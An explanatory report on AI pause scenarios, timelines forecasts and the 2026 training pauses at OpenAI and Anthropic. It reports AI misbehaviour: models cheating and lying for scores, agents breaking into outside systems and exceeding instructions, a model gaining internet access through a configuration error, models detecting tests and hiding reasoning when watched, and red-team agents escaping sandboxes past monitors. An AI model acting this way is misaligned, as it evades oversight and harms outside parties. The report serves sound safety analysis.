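# How long humans would stay in charge after a temporary AI pause: the main scenarios

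## What a temporary pause stops, and what it means for humans to stay in charge

A temporary pause in AI development is a stop to some or all work on more capable AI systems that is meant to end on a set date or when a condition is met. Proposals range from one company holding back one model for a few weeks to a treaty under which every country stays at today's level until researchers can show that going further is safe. Few people in the debate expect a pause to last forever. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blog post on a 2023 debate among people who already thought AI dangerous, most participants agreed that any pause would be temporary. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that members of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, think the world can slow the arrival of superintelligent AI but cannot prevent it.

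The period of human dominance is the time before AI surpasses people, when people still make the decisions that determine the future and AI systems cannot override them. A pause could lengthen this period, change what life is like during it, and change how it ends.

Competition makes any such extension harder. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, reproduces a joint statement supported by the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, among others. It says that society may need "the option to buy time", and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

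### Training, compute and takeoff

Training produces an AI model. Developers start with a huge set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. At first the outputs are gibberish. Training repeatedly compares them with examples, or scores the model's attempts at tasks, and adjusts the weights to improve the results. The finished weights are a computer file that a company can copy and run for millions of customers, and that a thief can steal.

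Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI. Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host who compared ways of slowing AI down, says two of the main sources of smarter models are more compute and better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips. She compares a cap on compute to a cap on a car's fuel, which works until engineers build a more efficient engine. Her example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in early 2025 released a model that rivalled the best American ones, reportedly trained with a fraction of the computing power.

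A model can be capable and still behave badly. Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers or society intend. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, argues in a set of three lectures, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), that present training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. He adds that penalties for cheating sometimes teach a model to cheat more cleverly. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives no single current approach more than a 50% chance of letting people control superintelligence.

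Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Top-expert-level AI matches or beats the best human experts in every field but is not yet superintelligent. Several proposals would stop development somewhere between these two levels.

Takeoff is the period in which AI automates AI research and capability rises much faster than before. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) explains the mechanism, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design, train and deploy their own more capable successors. Some of this automation already exists. OpenAI says its AI agents put in about three days of work for every day its human researchers work, according to Rodriguez. She concludes that a company that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind, but if a rival's AI could do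 all of the research, with thousands of copies working around the clock, the same pause could put the company several months behind.

### Better at the work, or holding the final say

People can dominate AI by being better than it at most work, or by holding final authority over what it does. For most of the history of computing both were true, so the distinction hardly mattered, but now it does. On GPQA, a test of doctoral-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, experts with PhDs answer roughly 65% correctly. The best GPT-4 baseline scored 39% in late 2023, and by 2026 the leading model scored about 94%, according to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026). Exam scores are a poor measure of how well a model would do a job, but people lost their lead on this test without losing any power to switch the models off.

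Final authority is a matter of power. Humans would lose it in what Christiano defines as an AI takeover, where AI systems pursue goals and control Earth in the sense that humans do today. In his definition, anyone who tried to stop them, even Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, draws a similar line in a post that appears in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He rejects turning governance over to AI and complains that people confuse this with the more prosaic prospect of AI driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

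Suppose AI does nearly all the work in a country, including writing software, running factories, treating the sick and drafting laws. Few people have jobs, but citizens still vote, and the government they elect decides on war, taxes and what AI developers may build. If human dominance means doing most of the work, it has ended there. But it may be intact if it means holding authority, just as a hospital board can dismiss its surgeons even though its members can't operate as well.

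The hospital board can ask surgeons from elsewhere for help, but in the imagined country, other AI systems might be the only reviewers able to follow an AI system's work. Similarly, BetaKit reports that Christiano expects large parts of AI development to soon become extremely hard for humans to follow, so people will rely on AI to review AI. The World Economic Forum essay argues more generally that as a system does more of the thinking, the person reviewing it has less first-hand command of the work and catches fewer errors. A parliament in that position could keep all its legal powers and still approve every proposal it received.

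The government holds final authority if it can give an order that the AI systems would resist, have people or machines carry it out, and learn from a source independent of those systems whether they did. The country must also be able to withstand the consequences of the order. If hospitals and power stations would fail within a day of a shutdown, the right to shut AI down is of little use. A country remains in the period of human dominance as long as it meets these conditions, even if few of its citizens work. Once it fails any of them, that period has ended there, even if the country still holds elections and its constitution gives humans final authority.

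People might also end the period of human control through a handover, the deliberate transfer of final authority over some decisions to AI systems. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes meeting people in San Francisco's AI industry who see handing control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes.

### Pauses, slowdowns and halts

In everyday talk, "pause" covers several policies. A slowdown, or pacing, deliberately limits the rate of development without stopping it. Rodriguez gives the example of a cap on the computing power a company may use to train a single model, with governments raising the cap only gradually. A temporary pause stops some or all of the work, then lets it resume. The 2023 open letter asked AI companies for a pause of this kind, with its length fixed in advance at six months.

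A conditional halt has no end date and lasts until somebody meets an exit condition, a stated test that allows the pause to end. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems, the most advanced ones, until the field has justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophic risk. A permanent halt is a worldwide stop with no intention of resuming. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2026) thinks that never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, and doubts that the choice will be available anyway, because real efforts at restraint will let too much development continue. A conditional halt can become permanent in practice if nobody can meet its exit condition.

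Safety checkpoints don't fit any of these categories. Developers continue until a model shows some dangerous capability, and then may not make it more powerful until they prove they can control it. Rodriguez compares this to requiring a skyscraper's builders to show that the structure is sound before they add floors. Carlsmith prefers this approach to a single long pause followed by a renewed race. He distinguishes "red-lighting" (stopping further progress) from "green-lighting" (approving the next step once it is safe enough), and argues that a scheme with only red-lighting is harder to get adopted and leaves the hardest questions for later.

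### What stops and what carries on

A pause can act on four parts of AI development, and they differ a good deal in how easily outsiders can see them.

- Large training runs are the most visible. They need big data centres with heavy power demands. In the 2023 debate the rule under discussion was a ban on models above a set amount of training compute, for example the amount that went into GPT-4.
- Research on algorithms is much harder to police, since it leaves little physical trace beyond the compute that experiments use. Carlsmith thinks a determined government could suppress it at home, as governments already do with some biological research, but that a rival abroad could rarely be sure of this. Christiano wants the AI companies to pause it anyway until they can secure their weights and research secrets.
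- Chip production depends on a handful of firms, among them ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, and TSMC, which manufactures the chips. A stop here would bite slowly, because the existing chips would keep working.
- Deployment is the release of a model for people to use. A company can finish a model and withhold it. The weights then sit on its servers, where hackers could steal them.

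Existing models usually stay in use during a pause. Rodriguez stresses that if companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, the public could keep using ChatGPT and businesses could find new uses for it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Rodriguez and Cox in an interview that even if capabilities froze at today's level, AI would bring a transformation on the scale of the internet over 20 years.

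Chip factories also usually keep running during a pause, so compute accumulates that developers may not use to train stronger models. This is called a compute overhang. When the pause ends, developers can use all of it at once, so capability jumps instead of rising gradually. According to Astral Codex Ten, this matters because gradual progress lets researchers find faults in relatively simple systems before they face a much more powerful one. The concern is strongest for pauses that don't restrict chip production.

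Most designs let safety research continue, since a pause is mainly supposed to give that research more time. But alignment researchers learn most from advanced models, and they may soon hand much of their work to AI systems that need compute of their own, so a rule strict enough to stop all risky work could stop safety research too. Knowledge also keeps spreading during a pause. Rivals outside it continue working, and the leading companies' methods leak or are stolen, which is why Christiano puts security ahead of almost everything else.

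### Four questions for every case

A pause could stop AI development at different levels of capability. A late stop gives alignment researchers better models to study, and Astral Codex Ten describes a "surgical pause" that would come right before dangerous AI. But nobody may recognise that moment, and by then a model worth stealing will exist. Christiano would slow down now, because he doubts that companies and governments yet have the security and risk management they would need to slow down later.

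A leader acting alone can pause only for as long as its lead lasts. If the West were two years ahead of China, the surgical pause could run for just under two years. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition of countries that controlled compute could be reasonably confident of maintaining a pause for at least a few years, but he doubts it could do so for decades.

A company can pause voluntarily, a government can require the companies in its territory to pause, and states can commit one another to a pause by treaty. Treaties need verification, meaning inspections and technical measures that let the parties check each other's compliance, because one party might resume development secretly or openly, which is called breakout. Carlsmith is more hopeful about domestic rules than about treaties. An inspector who judges whether a new model is safe may have to see how it works, and no country wants a rival's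 citizens in that job.

The condition for ending a pause can be too strict or too weak. Carlsmith warns against demanding something close to proof of safety, since the world runs other risks while it waits; he uses a figure of 0.1% a year for extinction-scale catastrophes unrelated to AI. A condition is too weak if a model can meet it without being safe. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's model Astra could detect around half the time that it was being tested, which makes good behaviour in those tests weak evidence of safety. Every open-ended pause has this serious problem, because its exit condition is only as reliable as the measurements behind it.

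Some of the cases are forecasts and others are recommendations. Christiano's estimate in the Patel interview, about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, is a forecast. The ten-year delay in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is explicitly a recommendation. Rodriguez and Cox report that the project gives this plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2026 analysis, which Carlsmith summarises, also gives advice, based on a model that counts only the interests of people alive today. Recommendations still rely on forecasts. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi writes that anyone who does not expect superintelligence soon should reject the AI 2040 plan and say so.

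| Case | Level at which development stops | Length | Who enforces it | What ends it | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | It does not stop | None | Nobody | Not applicable | Forecast |
| Company pauses of 2026 | The newest model in training | Weeks | The company itself | The company finishes its security work and tests | Actual events |
| Slowdown that uses up a lead | Ideally just before dangerous AI | One or two years | The leading company or its government | Rivals draw level | Recommendation |
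| Brief pause before superintelligence | The most advanced systems that developers can make safe | A few years at most | Left open; the model assumes full compliance | Further delay would cost people alive today more than it saves them | Recommendation from a model |
| AI 2040 treaty | Top-expert-level AI, in the mid-2030s | Ten years, with superintelligence in 2040 instead of 2030 | Each country over its own companies, with mutual verification | A managed move to superintelligence | Recommendation |
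| Halt until safety is shown | Today's frontier systems | Open-ended | States acting together | Justified confidence that progress can safely resume | Recommendation |

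## How long humans stay ahead if nobody pauses

The value of a pause depends on how much time people would have without one. Published estimates range from under a year to several decades. Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, but many are also predicting different events, which may happen ten years apart.

### The fast forecasts

In November 2026, Christiano gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, by which he meant AI that could overthrow a government. According to Zvi's summary of the interview with Patel, Christiano also puts the chance of people losing control of AI in that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers take no precautions that slow them down. In his lectures, Christiano sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He adds that any number here is subjective, because he has no quantitative model or similar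 past events to base it on.

In July, Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that full automation of AI research was as likely to come before the end of 2028 as after it. His estimate is now earlier. The AI Futures Project published its latest forecasts on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which Kokotajlo co-wrote. All of the project's forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human team without AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that top-expert-level AI, able to automate all white-collar work, arrives before 2028.

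These forecasts change a lot. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman AI researcher later moved from about 2030 to 2027. Zvi puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

Even among people who worry about an AI takeover, most expect the extreme risks in a few years, not a few months, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The magazine also notes that this circle is small. Christiano, for example, is married to Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, the nonprofit whose report prompted many of the new forecasts. Agreement among forecasters who revised their dates after reading the same report is weaker evidence than independent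 agreement would be.

### The measurement behind the new dates

METR, which tests AI models and studies their risks, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. In the resulting *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

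The main evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4. The industry as a whole may therefore have sped up much less than Anthropic.

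METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before, the same figure Lifland and colleagues use. In August, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the project's forecasting model gave less than a 4% chance of an effect this large by November.

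Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two caveats from METR. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better. The acceleration is also hard to see from outside. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that it becomes clear only when unreleased models are included.

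Outsiders can't check the rest because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The report is good evidence that AI now helps build AI, but much weaker evidence for any particular date.

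### The slower forecasts, and what each one dates

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction, in April and May 2026 and got much later dates. The median expert expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, and the median superforecaster expects it in 2047. The survey uses a strict definition of AGI, under which AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel gives a median chance of 80%. Without that assumption, the median date would be later.

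In July 2026, the community forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Similar numbers of people answered the two questions, so most of the four-year gap is probably due to the different definitions.

In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander dates several milestones separately. He defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and in June 2026 he gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034. His median estimate is that it will take four years to get from AGI to AI that is clearly smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He gives even odds that the point of no return, when people would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them, comes within ten years of AGI. In the scenario he considers most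 likely, AGI arrives in 2031 and the point of no return comes around the late 2030s or early 2040s.

The point of no return is the closest of these milestones to the end of human dominance. By Alexander's estimates, AI might match office workers next year, but people will probably stay in charge for another decade. He expects AI to take longer to spread through workplaces than to become superhuman, so most offices could still have their human staff when a laboratory builds superhuman AI. His median is ten years between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them.

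Differing definitions do not explain all of the disagreement between forecasts. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) forecasts when AI will fully automate remote work, which is close to the white-collar milestone in the AI Futures Project's forecast. Ege Erdil, then at the research group Epoch AI, gave a median of about 20 years and a 30% chance within ten. The AI Futures Project gives at least a 35% chance within about fourteen months. Erdil means work that AI actually does, whereas the project means work that it could do, but that difference can hardly explain such a large gap.

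Erdil bases his forecast on when the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, would match what the world pays for work that people could do remotely, which he estimates at about $20 trillion a year. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, that would take seven or eight years. But very fast growth usually slows. Internet companies' combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, and after the dotcom crash its growth rate fell by a factor of ten. A similar slowdown for AI would delay the date by decades.

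| Forecast | Made in | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | About one in three within a year |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can replace all human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
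| Astral Codex Ten | June 2026 | AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 50% by 2034 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | April–May 2026 | AI better than top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Erdil | April 2025 | Full automation of remote work | Median about 2045 |

Everything in the table from before November 2026 also predates METR's report. Some of those forecasters may have moved since.

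### Does AI research speed itself up?

Much of the remaining disagreement is about recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop that would drive a takeoff. AI that handles coding and routine experiments lets human researchers test more ideas, and some of those ideas yield a more capable model that does more of the research. For now, people judge which ideas are worth testing, a skill researchers call taste. Once AI has better taste than the best humans, research can continue without waiting for them.

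What happens next depends on whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If it does, progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed stock of chips, which researchers call a software-only singularity. A simple model by Tom Davidson, which Lifland and colleagues cite, puts superintelligence about a year away if this happens. If good ideas become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, the acceleration dies out.

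Erdil expects it to die out. He thinks a researcher's job is much messier than writing code, so automating it won't be much easier than automating remote work in general. He also thinks that experiments need compute and data, which extra thinking can't replace, and that many important software advances work only at large scale. Suppose half the time in a research project goes on thinking and coding and half on waiting for experiments to run. An AI system that did the thinking and coding twelve times faster would make the whole project only about 1.8 times faster, and even an infinitely fast one could at most double its speed. The usual reply is that a system with better taste would choose more informative experiments and so need fewer of them.

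Erdil gave only about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would run ten times faster for at least a few months in the next decade without much more compute. METR's twofold increase is far smaller. But Erdil also expected no substantial acceleration until AI had automated much of the economy, and if METR is right about the cause, he was wrong about that.

METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next twelve months. However, its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and Infobae reports that METR has little confidence in this conclusion. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that increased spending and other inputs account for much of the faster pace. A speed-up caused by Anthropic's spending would last only as long as its budget kept growing, while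 one caused by AI could be self-reinforcing.

The 2027 forecasts rest only partly on the loop. Lifland and colleagues also assumed that progress would continue at its recent rate without accelerating, and still got a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Extrapolating employees' reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. The project's full model, which includes the loop, gave a median of February 2027 when they matched it to the 1.7 figure, and a later date when they also matched it to a slower pace in May. The loop matters most after that stage, because it determines whether superintelligence comes months or many years after human researchers are no longer needed.

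Ramez Naam's objection applies to all of these methods. He compares benchmark forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. On real work, models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks give task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam concedes that exponential growth would soon close such a gap. Even a hundredfold gap is about seven doublings, which would take a little over two years at the four-month doubling time that Kokotajlo estimated in April. But Naam finds that task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

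The AI Futures Project had seen part of this problem, writing in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that nobody knows how long a task AI would have to complete on METR's tests to show that it could replace a company's programmers, or whether any length would be enough.

Naam's figures and METR's can both be right. Anthropic's researchers still direct the work and use AI mainly as an assistant. A model that is reliable only on 16-minute tasks can greatly speed up a laboratory if a person gives it hundreds of them and checks the results, but it can't replace that person. The fast forecasts require AI to take over that person's role within a year or so, and real-world data so far give little support for that.

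Mathematics is the best counterexample. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in a language that lets a computer check every step. AI performance on research tasks in mathematics and computer science, along with the METR report, made Christiano expect faster progress. But proofs are unusually easy to check, while it may take months to find out whether a decision about which line of AI research to fund was right.

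### A scenario in which the loop never starts

Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez (2025) wrote *A Medium Scenario* as a plausible illustration and expected to get details wrong. In it, AI takes over most office work but stays less intelligent than the smartest people. Developers make AI reliable and able to work for long periods, but its raw intelligence becomes harder and more expensive to improve. By spring 2027, about 4% of people are still smarter than the best models. Companies can use AI for most accounting, marketing and programming because few of those jobs need a genius.

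In this scenario, AI research is hard to automate because it needs unusual intelligence. The models can make slight progress on it, but they make mistakes and waste so much compute that the smartest humans remain the better investment. By summer 2027, companies have almost stopped hiring for knowledge work, and many young people are entering the trades instead. A humanoid robot under development could take those jobs too, perhaps within a year or two.

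People in this scenario lose their economic position years before they would lose final authority. The scenario also shows how heavily a long period of human dominance can depend on the assumption that AI stalls just below the best human minds. The mathematical results of 2026 make such a general stall less likely. A narrower stall, in which AI solves well-defined problems brilliantly but can't run a research programme, still fits Naam's data.

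### How long AI will need human hands

An AI system that outthinks everyone would still depend on people to make its chips and maintain the buildings that house them. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a discussion in Asterisk magazine, Cotra and Lee debate how long it will take AI to become self-sufficient, meaning that it could keep itself running and growing if every human died. It would have to operate mines, power stations and chip factories, and repair the robots that did the work.

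Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about robotics, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Lee bases his case on how slowly machines spread through the physical world. Six years ago he reported on small delivery robots that seemed ready to appear everywhere. They still haven't, although he sees no major technical barrier. Humanoid robots are further off. They can walk and dance, but to pick up an object without crushing it, they need touch sensors and fine control, and he thinks nobody can yet match those of the human hand. They also have to be cheap, and durable enough that a worn elbow motor doesn't send them back to the factory every week. Even after someone builds a good prototype, he expects it to take another 10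 to 20 years before there are hundreds of millions of such robots.

Cotra suspects that robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware. Factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year, so if AI learned to control them well, many could be put to use right away. If production then doubled every year, she would extrapolate the trend, as people do with solar panels. She also thinks that superintelligence might bypass robots by inventing small self-replicating machines based partly on biology. Lee doesn't rule this out, but says it could take decades.

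Lee and Cotra also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee argues that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists in Taiwan know which settings keep a particular machine working. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable system could rediscover much of it by trial and error. Lee doubts the profits would be large, since factories have probably already automated most routine tasks.

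Lee's slower timetable is the more convincing one for robots, because it draws on machines that worked in trials and then took years to spread. The argument is weaker if a superintelligence invents a different technology, because there is no track record for judging that possibility.

However, people would not stay in charge just because AI systems needed them for physical work. Lee accepts that an AI system could in theory make all of a society's important decisions while humans with cameras and earpieces carried out its instructions. He thinks this would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people do, although he hopes people would refuse. Christiano's routes to a takeover include hacking, persuasion and new weapons, and some of these could work while people still did most of the manual labour.

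The workers' power would depend on how many of them AI needs. Cotra guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions of people to keep running, and Lee agrees. With that many, a widespread refusal to work would shut the AI systems down, provided the workers could organise it and survive without what those systems supplied. Cotra wants researchers to track how the number falls. If it dropped to a few thousand, an AI system might be able to coerce or recruit enough people to do without everyone else.

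## The company pauses of 2026 and why they were short

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. None of the leading labs stopped. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training, although no law required it. The pauses lasted between 11 days and several weeks. They are the best evidence so far of what a company stops when it pauses and what it wants in place before it starts again.

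### OpenAI's summer pause

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that a different model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. The company defines that level in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards a model needs as it becomes more capable. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives these two events as the reasons for slowing down.

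Right after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet through a tool. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the other work case by case.

It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. This stage of training, in which a model's attempts at tasks are scored, is risky because the model is already skilled and often has tools, but may not have finished its safety training.

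The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it restarted on 28 August, and the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training, other research and work on customer products continued during the pause.

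Before restarting, OpenAI wanted stronger barriers around its models, closer monitoring and better evidence that the models would behave. In the new monitoring, detectors inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a small piece of text. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine what the model did and why. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the activity.

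This monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored models use, and that expense continues long after the pause. The investigation was cheap compared with frontier training. Experts told Fortune that its computing power probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI says the wider security work came at "great cost" and delayed its research, but gives no total.

The evidence about behaviour was weaker than the evidence about security. OpenAI built a test in which a model facing very hard hacking tasks could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems instead. Its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But Astra can often tell when it is being tested. Rodriguez adds that Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. According to Rodriguez, testers also told OpenAI that they couldn't determine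 whether the model was safe. OpenAI still released Astra in early September, but limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

### The September pause and its end

The second pause began on 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run. A research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models.

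News reports at the time also linked the decision to the discovery that OpenAI's agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites over the summer. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reported that OpenAI would not resume training until it was confident that further safeguards were in place. The company expected to need more pauses as the technology developed and new problems appeared.

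OpenAI's pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The main new condition was that frontier training would have no live internet access. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* explains that models now practise on stored copies of web pages inside several layers of barriers, so an agent that gets past one still faces the others.

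OpenAI tested those barriers by telling teams of its own agents to break out. The agents escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they found. According to The Tribune, it then reported that none of the escape routes was both easy to use and hidden from its monitors. That is a fairly low standard, because it allows for a route that takes real effort, which a more capable model may find easy.

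The public learned these details on 23 October, three weeks after training resumed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also describes a separate review in which METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several weaknesses earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

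OpenAI wants a more formal procedure. On 28 September, three days before the restart, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be safety cases, which industries such as aviation use to argue in detail, from evidence, that a system is safe enough. OpenAI calls this an aspiration for AI because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

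In late September, OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the finished successor to Astra, after the model did worse in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, OpenAI cites this decision and its training pauses as examples of how it paces development. Withholding a model costs sales, but the company could keep selling the original Astra and use what it had learned from the new model in its research.

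### Anthropic's two pauses

In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into outside organisations during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, the company said it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. An environment is a set of practice tasks and the computer systems where a model attempts them. A company can switch off the dangerous ones, such as those that involve hacking, and keep training on the rest.

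The company's next pause was broader, and no incident prompted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model acquires its general abilities from a huge amount of data. The delay runs for at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wants to use the time to make the model's weights harder to steal and improve its alignment, and says he will extend the delay if progress by January isn't good enough.

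Alongside its six-week pause, Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to teams responsible for safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are following them, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). The company has also fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. The staff moves could matter more than the pause if people stay in their new jobs after January.

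But Amodei acknowledges that smaller research experiments continue and will make up for some of the delay. A better training method discovered in December could go straight into the model that Anthropic starts training in January.

Anthropic also introduced a rule that it must wait 14 days after finishing a new frontier model before using it to build the next one. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement by delaying the point at which each model can speed up work on its successor. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recommends 60 to 90 days, which is more than four times as long. He says the company may lengthen its waiting period.

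### Why it is expensive to wait

UNN attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 to commercial pressure from investors, who want new models as soon as possible. OpenAI instead says it restarted once it had made its fixes, and Anthropic says it will restart when it is satisfied with its security. The companies' explanations and UNN's can both be true, because a company under pressure to resume has good reason to choose conditions it can meet in weeks.

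The most immediate concern is losing customers. While one company waits, its rivals can release better models and win over its customers, investors and best researchers, as Rodriguez argues. The leading companies are close enough for this to happen quickly. Amodei writes, in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week pause would use up half of a three-month lead.

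The longer a pause lasts, the more revenue a company loses. Suppose a company's revenue doubles every six months and all the growth comes from new models. If a six-week pause delays every later model by six weeks, revenue at any later date will be about 15% lower than it would have been. A one-year pause would make it 75% lower. Real losses could be smaller, since customers are still finding new uses for existing models, or larger if customers leave for a rival.

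AI companies commit to data centres, chips and electricity years in advance, and they must pay for them even if the next model is late. During a pause of a few weeks, they can use spare chips to serve customers or run safety tests, so little is wasted. During a pause of a year or more, new data centres would keep opening, and companies would have to pay for them with revenue from older models.

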